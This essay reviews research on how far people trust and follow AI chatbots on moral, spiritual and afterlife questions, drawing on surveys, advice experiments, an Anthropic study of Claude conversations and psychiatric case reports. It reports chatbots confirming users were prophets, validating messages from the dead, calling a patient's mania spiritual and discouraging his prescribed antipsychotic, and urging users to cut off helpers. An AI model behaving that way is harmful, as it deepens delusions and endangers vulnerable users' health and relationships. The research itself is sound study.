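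Someone could agree without trusting AI if she thinks neither pastors nor chatbots know anything about God. That explanation is less likely for practicing Christians, 48 percent of whom said they would at least somewhat trust AI's advice on growing spiritually, and 54 percent on having a sense of meaning or purpose. Among 442 Protestant pastors in a separate survey, the figures were 12 and 6 percent.

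Many people trust AI and worry about it at the same time. In the same survey, 83 percent of practicing Christians were concerned that AI would misinterpret scripture. Since 48 percent trusted AI with their spiritual growth, at least 31 percent must have both trusted it and had this concern. Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI’s impact on Christianity* reports that 61 percent of 1,200 Protestant churchgoers surveyed were concerned about AI's role in their religion.

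Americans were less receptive to AI when Pew Research Center asked a different question in June 2025. *Views of AI’s impact on society and human abilities* (2025) reports that 73 percent said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith, and 66 percent said it should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. Pew surveyed 5,023 adults from a panel that it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, which is a sounder method than Barna's online quotas. Barna's partner, the technology company Gloo, also had an interest in the subject because it sells AI tools to churches.

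The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. If 73 percent of people want AI to have no role in matters of faith, up to 27 percent might accept one, close to Barna's 30 percent. The surveys also measure different opinions, since a person can think AI gives good advice about God and still want people to get such advice from one another.

Fewer people use AI for faith than say they would trust it. Barna's *Practicing Christians are Adopting AI Rapidly* found that about a third of practicing Christians had asked AI for spiritual guidance or about the Bible in the past month, and such questions were among the least common uses listed. Roughly four in ten said AI had helped them with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth. Some of that help must have been with things they could check, such as where to find a verse.

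Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) found that in February 2026, 49 percent of US adults used chatbots and 10 percent used them for emotional support or advice. The published questions don't cover faith, but someone who asks a chatbot for support after a death could easily go on to ask where the dead person is now.

### Religious people ask AI more often

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, reports two studies of 348 and 347 Americans, most of them Christians. Participants who said they prayed and went to services more often also tended to say they asked AI chatbots for moral advice more often, even though their religion already offers plenty. The correlation was 0.31 in one study and 0.33 in the other, so religious behaviour accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people ask. The link remained after the researchers allowed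 for age, education, income and politics.

Much of the link between religious practice and seeking moral advice from AI seems to come from a general habit of seeking advice. Participants also reported how often they sought moral advice from 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI, and those who prayed and worshipped more consulted these sources more too. The researchers estimate that this habit accounts for about 70 percent of the link in one study and 45 percent in the other, while seeing AI as a moral authority accounts for a little over a fifth in each. Once they had taken these two factors into account, a general respect for authority and a tendency to see chatbots as humanlike made no measurable difference.

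This looks more like weighing an AI's answer as one piece of evidence than letting it replace one's own reasons. A woman who asks her sister, a neighbour and ChatGPT is probably not treating ChatGPT as the last word. The link was also stronger among people who found other sources of moral advice easy to reach, so AI doesn't seem to have been mainly a substitute for people who lacked human advisers.

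However, Zheng and colleagues relied on people's own reports, and some people pick high numbers on every scale. This habit alone would create a link between how often people report praying, asking friends and asking AI. The study also measured how often people ask for advice, not whether they follow it, and it asked about moral advice, which concerns lying or money more than rebirth.

### Opposite advice on the same dilemma

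Researchers can measure how far people follow advice even when nobody knows the right answer. They give opposite advice to two similar groups and then ask both the same question. If the groups disagree, the advice probably caused the difference, and it must have pushed one group the wrong way, whichever answer is right.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, tested whether ChatGPT's advice changes how people judge a moral dilemma. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, they asked it in several wordings whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. They showed each participant one of these answers, then asked whether it would be right to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Most people usually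 think pushing him is wrong, but in this experiment the majority view depended on which answer participants had read. Knowing that the answer came from ChatGPT made almost no difference.

Participants were mostly unaware of this influence. Eighty percent said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but the judgments they said they would have made still leaned toward the advice they had received. Only 67 percent thought other participants would have judged the same without the advice. If people can't tell how much a chatbot has influenced them, surveys of how far they trust AI may be a poor measure of how far they follow it.

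*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a second experiment by the same researchers, which tested whether ChatGPT's arguments explained its influence. They showed some participants the full answer, with its arguments, and others only the recommendation. They also told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor. The table gives the share of each group that then thought it right to push the stranger.

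| Source of the advice | After advice to push | After advice not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The arguments made no reliable difference. The last row also shows that researchers can measure how often people follow wrong advice without knowing which answer is right. Whether pushing the stranger is right or wrong, 77 percent of the people who received the wrong advice from ChatGPT gave the wrong answer, compared with 23 percent of those who received the right advice.

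*Justification optional* (2026), the published version, again reports that people accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them. Krügel and colleagues suspect that the dilemma itself is the cause, because advice offers people an easy way out of a hard choice. Participants' later ratings fit this explanation. People who had followed ChatGPT saw it as less of a moral authority than followers of the moral advisor saw him, but they found the same advice more plausible. The researchers think these participants may have followed the advice first and justified it to themselves later.

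These gaps are very large, but they would probably be smaller in ordinary life. Few people have a settled view about pushing strangers off bridges, so advice can sway them more easily than it could sway someone who has believed in heaven for 40 years. The researchers also counted only the people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. In the first experiment that left 767 out of 1,851, and it presumably excluded the people who had paid least attention to the advice.

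Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found limits to the effect in two studies with 1,925 participants. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions, including some outside ethics, about as much as an expert's did, but it had less influence on decisions that people based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence, regardless of how much they trusted AI. The implications for the grieving mother in Chennai are unclear, because she may have both strong negative emotions and a great fear of getting the answer wrong.

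### A foolish adviser is as persuasive as a sensible one

People rarely face trolley problems, so Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday dilemmas in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In one, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 online. The researchers had GPT-4o write a few sentences recommending the generous choice and a few recommending the selfish one. All the participants lived in the UK. Ethan Landes also co-wrote the paper on authority machines and inspiration machines.

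In their first study, some of the 189 participants believed that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. They then used a 100-point scale from selfish to generous to mark what the person in the dilemma should do. Those who had read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than those who had read generous advice. The advice had no more influence when participants believed it came from the philosopher, yet they rated him as more reliable than ChatGPT, and as more trustworthy when the advice was generous. They rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for the generous advice.

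The second study gave 490 people direct experience of how good an AI's advice was. Participants first answered either the laptop dilemma or another one. They then asked questions of an AI called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o following secret instructions to give half of them useful advice and the rest nonsense. When one person asked how to handle a group project whose members weren't doing their share, the nonsense version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useful version at 38 and the nonsense version at −33. Finally, everyone saw sensible advice on their original dilemma, which appeared to come from the same AI, and answered the dilemma again.

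The researchers' statistical model implies these average shifts on the 100-point scale:

| AI's earlier advice | After selfish advice | After generous advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 17.6 points more selfish | 6.2 points more generous |
| Foolish | 17.6 points more selfish | 11.5 points more generous |

The foolish AI influenced people at least as much as the useful one, and the difference in the last column could easily be due to chance. Selfish advice may have had more effect because most people started out fairly generous and had more room to become less generous.

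This isn't necessarily irrational, since an adviser with poor judgment can still give a good reason, and the advice that counted was sensible in both groups. The sensible advice also seems to have improved people's opinion of the foolish AI, whose average rating rose from −33 to about 0. If people were weighing the reasons for themselves, they were doing what pessimists about moral deference recommend.

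### Good reasons, no reasons and squirrels

To test whether people were weighing the reasons, Landes and colleagues ran a third study with 663 people, in which AdviceAI always recommended the selfish choice. One group read the original advice with its good reasons, and another read a recommendation followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma. The last group read absurd reasons, for example that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200, or that fortune-telling squirrels predict the higher price will make the seller a legend.

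People who saw the AI's recommendation without reasons became about 7 points more selfish, and adding good reasons did not make it significantly more persuasive in statistical terms. Absurd reasons backfired, making people about 7 points more generous, although the researchers hadn't predicted this and advise caution about it. They conclude that people usually defer to the AI's recommendation after a quick check that it "seems good enough". Philosophers would call the absurd reasons a defeater, meaning information that removes or weakens a reason to believe a source.

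The result casts doubt on the hope that people will use an AI's reasons without adopting its verdicts, though participants thought they were doing so. Those who read good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, but their answers shifted no more than those of people who read none. Participants mostly reported that the AI's advice hadn't affected their answers.

The study doesn't settle the matter, though. The published averages imply that advice with good reasons moved people by about 10 points, and advice without reasons by about 7. That difference could be chance, but the study can't rule out that good reasons helped a little. The advice without reasons also reminded people that they could get $300 instead of $200, which is the main argument for breaking the promise. The extra $100, and not the AI, may have persuaded some of the people who got that advice.

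Quickly checking whether advice sounds absurd would probably protect people less in religion, where they disagree about what is absurd. Most readers would see no warning sign in a fluent, respectful reply about karma.

### When the task has a right answer

Psychologists first studied automation bias with tasks whose answers they knew. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated plane, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed problems that it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted them. The researchers could call this a bias because the students had a better source in front of them and neglected it. A person who asks a chatbot about the afterlife has no instrument that would give her the answer, so if she makes a mistake, it isn't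 because she neglected one.

When answers are known, people can also find out how good an adviser is. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues found that people became reluctant to rely on a forecasting algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even if they had seen it do better than a human. Landes and colleagues cite earlier research in which people took more advice from good advisers than from poor ones. By contrast, AdviceAI's bad record did not reduce its influence on moral questions.

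According to research that Krügel and colleagues review, people who receive advice after making an estimate tend to stick too closely to their first number, but they accept advice more readily when choosing between options. Resolving a moral dilemma and deciding whether to believe in an afterlife are both choices, so people may be easier to influence on the very questions where an adviser's quality is hardest to judge. But the experiments used different tasks and different machines, often decades apart, so the lack of checkable answers may not explain the difference.

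### Advice on people's own lives

Changing a mark on a scale is easier than acting on advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, to see whether people act on AI advice. Most of the 2,302 participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group, who had also received suggestions from the AI.

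People followed advice on serious matters too. Of those who described their problem as very severe, 62 percent said they had done what the AI suggested. People were about as likely to follow advice with large or irreversible consequences as advice with small ones. Giving the AI personal information about the user raised the rate of following advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. The researchers also varied how specific and cautious the advice was, but neither made a reliable difference.

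Religious believers were more likely than others to follow the advice, as were younger people and experienced chatbot users. Luettgau and colleagues don't know why. Believers may ask about problems that are easier to act on, or they may be more inclined to take anyone's advice, which would fit the habit of asking around that Zheng and colleagues found. The trial didn't cover religious questions, so it can't show whether believers would also accept what an AI told them about God.

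All these figures depend on what people said they had done, and some may have misremembered or wanted to please the researchers. "Following the advice" could also mean anything from taking a walk to leaving a husband.

The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies. The researchers combined several questionnaires on mood, health and satisfaction into a single score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Within the personal-issue group, those whose AI knew more about them did slightly better at the follow-up, but no better than the hobby group. On short screening tests for depression and anxiety, about 6 to 8 percent of people got noticeably worse, whatever they had talked about.

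People who followed the advice reported greater well-being afterwards than people who didn't. But this was equally true of advice about hobbies, so it may only mean that people who are ready to make changes tend both to take advice and to feel better. Among chatbot users in general, 74 percent said in Pew Research Center's 2026 survey that chatbots neither help nor hurt their happiness, while 16 percent said they help and 9 percent said they hurt.

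These results weaken one practical argument for asking a chatbot about the dead, that the conversation might do some good even if the answer is unreliable, because a conversation about gardening might do as much. But the trial tested a single session with a general sample of the public who weren't in crisis, and it used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The trial can't show what months of conversation do for someone in mourning.

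It is also more reasonable to follow advice about health or work, because a man who goes to bed earlier at GPT-4o's suggestion will soon notice whether he sleeps better. But a mother who accepts that her daughter has been reborn may base many decisions on that belief before anything prompts her to question it.

### AI predictions and horoscopes

In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) told 238 people that AI, astrology and a personality test would each predict how they behave as investors. Participants filled in questionnaires and played an investment game, then read predictions they had no way to check. The researchers had made up all the predictions, giving half the participants good news about their future investments and the other half bad news.

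People generally found the predictions convincing. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the AI predictions 0.66 points more valid than the astrological ones. People who believed the astrological predictions were more likely to believe the AI ones, as were people who believed more in paranormal things such as ghosts and psychic powers. The estimates imply a gap of about 1.6 points between the participants with the weakest and the strongest paranormal beliefs. Lee and colleagues found no evidence that analytical thinkers were more sceptical of the AI.

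People also rated unfavorable predictions 1.19 points less valid than favorable ones, whatever the source, although all were equally baseless. A similar preference would make a mourner more willing to believe a chatbot that promises a reunion than one that doubts it. If the chatbot also leans toward comforting answers, the two tendencies would reinforce each other.

The researchers call belief in AI predictions a kind of "rational superstition", which goes further than their evidence. Part of the correlation may come from people who give high ratings to everything. People also have more reason to think a computer can learn something about how they invest by watching them than to think their star sign reveals it. But the participants had no way of telling that the AI knew nothing about them, and most didn't assume so.

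### Robots in temples

The studies that come closest to measuring a change in religion used robots. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues studied visitors to Kodaiji, the Kyoto temple where the android Mindar preaches. According to The Medical Republic's *Gimme that old time human-mediated religion*, they spent six weeks surveying 422 people who had heard a sermon from either Mindar or a human. They gave each person 1,000 yen to keep or donate to the temple. People found the human preacher more credible, and 80 percent of his listeners donated, compared with 68 percent of Mindar's.

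The visitors hadn't been assigned to a preacher at random, so Mindar's audience may have included more sightseers. The researchers therefore ran an experiment at a Taoist temple in Singapore and randomly assigned 239 people to watch a human or a robot preach. People who watched the robot found both the preacher and the temple less credible.

This seems to contradict the experiments on moral advice, in which people followed an AI although they trusted it less than a human. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people are more likely to adopt a belief when they see its teachers make sacrifices for it, which may explain the difference. A monk who has given up marriage and property shows that he means what he preaches, but a robot has nothing to give up. Someone who wants help with a dilemma about a laptop may not care how her adviser lives. The technology also differed, since Mindar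 only recites a sermon that people wrote, while a chatbot can talk with people about their own troubles.

Donations and ratings of credibility don't measure people's beliefs about God. A visitor could leave Kodaiji unimpressed by the robot and just as sure of rebirth as before. An experiment cited by Landes and colleagues suggests that chatbots can change firmly held beliefs. Short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent on average, with no significant rebound after two months. But conspiracy theories usually make claims about public events, which an AI can answer with evidence, and it has no comparable evidence about what happens after death.

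None of these experiments measured people's belief in God or an afterlife before and after a conversation with an AI. As in the trolley experiments, a chatbot could argue for an afterlife with one group and against it with another. The difference in belief between the groups a month later would show how much people had deferred to the chatbot, whether or not an afterlife exists. It would be hard to justify including recently bereaved people, although they may be the most likely to ask an AI about an afterlife.

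## What happens to people who rely on AI for faith and meaning

If a chatbot leads a woman to believe in rebirth, nobody can show whether it has misled her. But researchers can find out whether people like her regret what they do next, cut off their families or end up in hospital. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to rate about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did this work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

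### Beliefs, values and actions

In this study, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs about reality less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less true to their values. Sharma and colleagues imagine a woman deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could mislead her into thinking the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting the economy first when she cares more about nature, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express her view. Deference alone doesn't count, since children reasonably defer to their parents.

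A transcript rarely shows what a person values or does afterwards, so the study mainly measured the potential for harm. One Claude model screened out conversations with little bearing on these risks, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the remaining 110,000. It also rated circumstances that might make harm more likely, such as treating the AI as an authority. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these rates for severe cases:

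| What the AI rated | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments that aren't the user's own | "I only trust your ethical guidance" | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions against the user's values | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | 1 in 3,900 |
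| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

Personal subjects carried more risk. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms. The share was about 5 percent for health, about 5 percent for society and culture, and below 1 percent for software. The study has no separate figure for religion, but the risk there may be high, because Anthropic's research on personal guidance found Claude more sycophantic about spirituality than about relationships.

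Among the risky conversations, signs of actual harm were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or felt attached to it. People who are already unwell may be more inclined to defer, so deferring did not necessarily cause the harm.

These figures are approximate. Claude's ratings matched a person's on 74 percent of 50 other conversations and came within one level on 96 percent. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow anyone over several months.

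### Prophets, gurus and messages from the dead

An AI sorted similar conversations into groups and summarised each group to protect users' privacy, so the quoted phrases are illustrations, not exact quotations. In one group, users believed they were prophets, shamans or God, and Claude told them this was "CONFIRMED". In another, Claude described people's past lives and karma as fact, and some users called it their guru and made major decisions based on what it said. Others addressed it as "Lord" or the Archangel Michael and asked its permission to go to sleep.

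Users in a less severe group asked Claude to interpret dreams, signs and mystical experiences. Many of these users dismissed human advisers, and some described themselves as above their teachers, though some still prayed or occasionally went to church. The study doesn't report how large these groups were. Users who treated Claude as an authority more often saw it as a mentor than as a god.

The AI rater is instructed to count it as distortion when someone treats religion, astrology or tarot as a factual authority that overrides medical, financial or safety information, but not when someone uses them for reflection. In one example of a severe case, a user reports receiving instructions from her dead mother, and the AI tells her that the messages are real and that she should follow their advice about money.

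A spiritualist would object that this rating assumes the dead don't send messages. But the rating can be defended without that assumption, because the AI had no way of knowing whether the messages were real and confirmed them anyway. Sharma and colleagues call specific claims about things nobody can know "false precision", and found it to be the second most common way that Claude risked distorting reality, after sycophancy. A chatbot that assured a mourner there is no afterlife would be making the same mistake, though the rater might overlook it because it is instructed to go by scientific and expert consensus.

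### Why false beliefs bring less regret

About 0.05 percent of the conversations (roughly 700) contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and about 0.02 percent (270) contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. The users in the second group had typically sent a partner, ex or relative a message that Claude had written. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most of the people who adopted false beliefs kept them, even though some had lost money or ended relationships. The researchers found no one in this sample who had clearly adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own.

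They also studied more than 500,000 other conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated conversations with potential for harm higher than average. Their ratings were well below average when they seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that wasn't theirs, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

Part of this difference comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They recognised misguided actions partly by users' regret, and people who regret following advice rarely give it a thumbs up. They recognised adopted beliefs partly by remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which tend to come from satisfied users. The finding about value judgments deserves the least weight, because the researchers never found a clear example to test that measure on.

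The difference is still plausible, because people need evidence to realize they were wrong. A man who sends his ex-girlfriend a message that Claude wrote may learn within an hour that she has blocked him. Someone who wrongly thinks his colleagues are spying on him could discover that they aren't. But nothing that happens to the mother in Chennai will show her whether her daughter has been reborn. She might regret paying for a rite, or change her mind after talking to a friend, but either could happen even if the belief were true.

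Good ratings are therefore no evidence that a chatbot is right about the dead, and a company that trained its chatbot on those ratings could reinforce a wrong answer indefinitely. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind companies use to score replies during training. On 360 invented prompts, picking the replies it scored highest did not much change how common risky replies were. This kind of training may not make the problem worse, but it doesn't seem to fix it.

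### Delusions with spiritual themes

Psychiatrists have begun to describe patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots. This is sometimes called "AI psychosis", though that is not a recognised diagnosis. According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a review of the subject, a common theme in the reported cases is a spiritual awakening or messianic mission. Other patients believe the AI is conscious or even godlike, or that it loves them.

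*You're Not Crazy*, a 2025 report by the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues, describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. He had been a software engineer, and she thought he had left behind a digital version of himself for her to unlock. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* quotes the chatbot reassuring her that the door between them was "just waiting for you to knock again in the right rhythm." Her delusions went away after hospital treatment, but she became psychotic again three months later.

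*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s and draws on a transcript of his conversations with ChatGPT. He had taken magic mushrooms, ketamine and cocaine, then slept about five hours in six nights, and he believed he was having a spiritual awakening. ChatGPT told him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment" and, when he asked why he was in hospital, suggested that his experience might be "spiritual, not pathological". It gave him some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he refused it. The doctors detained him under mental health law, and he eventually recovered.

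Nobody could have proved to this man that he wasn't having a spiritual awakening. His doctors didn't need to, because they could see that he had hardly slept, was agitated and was racing from one idea to the next. ChatGPT called his condition spiritual, which gave him a reason to ignore signs of illness that anyone could check. A religious belief alone isn't usually a sign of illness if it is normal in the patient's religion, so psychiatrists wouldn't usually call a Hindu mother delusional for thinking her daughter has been reborn.

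Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe a 29-year-old mother of two, with no psychiatric history, who first asked ChatGPT for marriage advice. She later asked whether it could reach other planes of reality, like a Ouija board, and it answered that "the guardians are responding right now". She came to believe that one of the guardians was her true partner.

Some chatbots also turned users against people who might have corrected them. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists the case of a person with bipolar disorder whose chatbot encouraged them to cut off helpers as the person's "New Age" delusions grew. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a user discussing whether AI is conscious presented articles and friends' accounts as counterevidence, and the chatbot dismissed them.

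### How common this is and what causes it

Some of the best figures come from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that 28 of the center's 215,712 mental health patients between December 2022 and April 2026, or about 1 in 7,700, had psychosis linked to chatbot use. Of these patients, 61 percent were in their first episode. The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64 percent of cases and was the subject of the delusion in 21 percent, but it rarely set off new symptoms.

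The true number at Vanderbilt may be higher, since doctors can't record chatbot use that they don't ask about. The study covered only one medical centre and used a rating system that nobody has clinically validated. Because it counted patients, it can't show how often psychosis develops among all chatbot users.

OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. Some people in any group of 800 million would be ill anyway, so the estimate doesn't mean that ChatGPT made them ill. It also doesn't show how many of these people had religious delusions.

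In PBS's *What to know about AI psychosis and the effect of AI chatbots*, Pierre said that chatbots probably worsen existing problems much more often than they create new ones. It is hard to tell which happened to his own patient. She had no history of psychosis, and he told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the idea of reaching her brother arose only during a night of heavy chatbot use. But she was also taking prescription stimulants and was short of sleep. Shah and Morrin think drugs are the more likely cause of their patient's illness and that ChatGPT's contribution, if any, is speculative.

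Illness can also lead people to chatbots. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, says that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, suggest that a chatbot might then build up a delusion by mirroring the user's language, personalizing its replies and agreeing too readily. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

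Newer models may be safer. Twenty-four of the 28 Vanderbilt cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024, although more people were also using chatbots by then. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), raters' comments describe GPT-4o reinforcing delusions and GPT-5 challenging them more, though GPT-5 sometimes reinforced and challenged a delusion in the same sentence. Both models are now old, so these cases may overstate the current risk.

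### What people say they gain

Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed about 5,400 Reddit posts and their comments from communities devoted to AI companions, mental health, religion and related subjects. People wrote that a chatbot was available at any hour, didn't judge them and saved them from burdening their friends. One person saw a therapist only every month or two and used AI to vent between appointments. Another, who had felt emotionally numb, opened up to an AI and became more aware of their feelings.

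A Buddhist with no suitable teacher nearby asked an AI to translate the Heart Sutra, and preferred that to nothing. Huang and colleagues found more than 20 similar discussions. Most people in the Muslim and Christian communities were sceptical, and some complained that ChatGPT invents quotations or tells users what they want to hear. One Christian found its guidance on faith helpful but worried about turning to it more than to God.

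People can get these benefits even if the chatbot is wrong about God, and they can judge for themselves whether they felt less alone or found the words for a question. For a woman who is afraid to tell her family that she is losing her faith, being able to say so may matter more than the reply. But people who post on Reddit may not be typical, and the UK trial found that discussing personal problems with an AI led to no lasting gain in well-being compared with discussing hobbies with it.

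AI's constant availability can also do harm. Shah and Morrin's patient recalled that his conversation never ended because the computer could always reply. One Reddit user described a grieving friend who found ChatGPT therapeutic but was spending hours a day on it and skipping their usual weekend visits to Buddhist centres.

### Do people lose the ability to judge for themselves?

Some of the Claude conversations seem to fit Landes and colleagues' worry that people who take moral advice on trust will lose moral skills. Users said things like "I can't think for myself anymore" and asked whether to shower or eat first. But a single conversation can't show that someone's judgment has declined, and these people may have turned to Claude because they already found decisions hard.

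Sharma and colleagues measured what happened to people in conversations, but not whether those people lost skills. They consider losing a skill disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or to live by their values. They would count losing the ability to tell what matters to you, for example, but not forgetting how to navigate by the stars.

Other experiments are closer to the question but don't answer it. Sharma and colleagues cite research in which people became less willing to repair a conflict after talking to a sycophantic AI, and in which writing with an opinionated AI shifted the opinions people expressed. These are changes in what people want or write, so the same people might still reason as well as before without the AI.

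Some Reddit users described gaining skills rather than losing them. One said that talking to an AI companion was like talking to a version of yourself and could build self-understanding. Another spent so long chatting that it affected their work, then set limits and had the AI hold them to their plans. Huang and colleagues warn that chatbots may gradually distort moral reasoning, but they didn't test anyone's reasoning, so this is their interpretation. Users' own impressions are also weak evidence, because someone whose judgment about God has weakened may have no equivalent of the GPS failure that shows a driver she can no longer read a map.

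A better test would randomly assign some people to discuss moral and religious questions with a chatbot for several months, and others to discuss them with friends. Everyone would then work through unfamiliar questions without AI. Graders who didn't know which group each person was in would judge how well they explained their reasons and whether they noticed objections. The graders wouldn't have to agree about God, because they would be judging the reasoning, not the conclusions. The results might depend on how people had used the chatbot, since asking it to criticise your argument gives you more practice at reasoning than asking it what to believe.

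## How an AI should answer such questions

How far people defer to a chatbot may depend partly on how it answers. Suppose the family in Chennai asks one whether their daughter still exists in some form. Here are five ways it could respond, with invented replies:

| Way of answering | How the reply might go | Position that favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | "I can't answer that, but a teacher you trust might help." | Authority belongs to religious traditions |
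| Survey the main views | "Many Hindus believe in rebirth, Christians and Muslims in resurrection. Materialists think death is the end." | Take an AI's reasons but not its verdicts, if the survey includes arguments |
| Answer from within the family's tradition | "In the Gita, Krishna compares death to changing worn-out clothes." | Authority belongs to religious traditions |
| Give its own view | "I think it's unlikely, perhaps 30 percent, because minds seem to depend on brains." | A capable AI is an authority, or its answer is one piece of evidence |
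| Ask questions | "What would have to survive for it to still be her?" | Take an AI's reasons but not its verdicts |

If the AI declines to answer, the family has no verdict to defer to, but they may then ask a less careful chatbot. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to think and behave, tells Claude never to assume that an unhelpful answer is safe.

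If the chatbot surveys different views, the family can draw their own conclusion, though they still rely on it to choose which views to include. If it answers from within their tradition, they have to trust its account of Hinduism, which they can check. But it can easily slip from "Krishna teaches that the self is reborn" to "your daughter has been reborn", which they can't check.

A chatbot invites the most deference when it gives its own view. A user can accept that view on authority without knowing the reasons for it, but needs the reasons to weigh it as evidence. Asking the user open questions invites the least deference, but a recently bereaved woman may not want to discuss personal identity.

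A reply can combine these styles because the family's question has several parts. The chatbot could explain what the Gita teaches, admit that there is no agreed way to check whether this teaching is true, and ask the mother what she wants to do about the rites.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic doesn't want Claude to tell even white lies. In one of its examples, a person whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily say no, but it can point out that things are clearer in hindsight and that the person's grief reflects how much they cared. By the same standard, Claude shouldn't assure the mother that her daughter is at peace just to soothe her.

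Claude may keep its opinions to itself, but it may not be deliberately vague to avoid controversy, which Anthropic calls "epistemic cowardice". So it can say "I'd rather not give my opinion on this", but it may not offer a vague paragraph about everyone finding their own truth. Anthropic also wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking. It lists religion among the subjects on which reasonable people disagree. Its more detailed guidance, such as not volunteering opinions, is about politics and social issues, so Claude has to judge how far to apply it to questions about God.

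Claude can also explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that it is answering within the practice, and the user can always ask what it thinks of tarot. The same reasoning clearly applies to someone who asks what the Gita says about death, but less clearly to the mother, who may be asking about both her religion's teaching and her daughter's actual fate in the same sentence.

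Anthropic accepts that people can sensibly depend on an AI they can't easily check, as they depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that the source is reliable and they adjust their trust to how reliable it is. Nobody can show that an AI is reliable about life after death, and without that evidence people have little basis for adjusting their trust.

Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message, because its responses work more like policies than individual choices. Of 1,000 people who ask whether a dead child still exists, most may want comfort or information, but a few may be considering suicide to join the child. For them, a confident promise of reunion could be dangerous, even if it is true.

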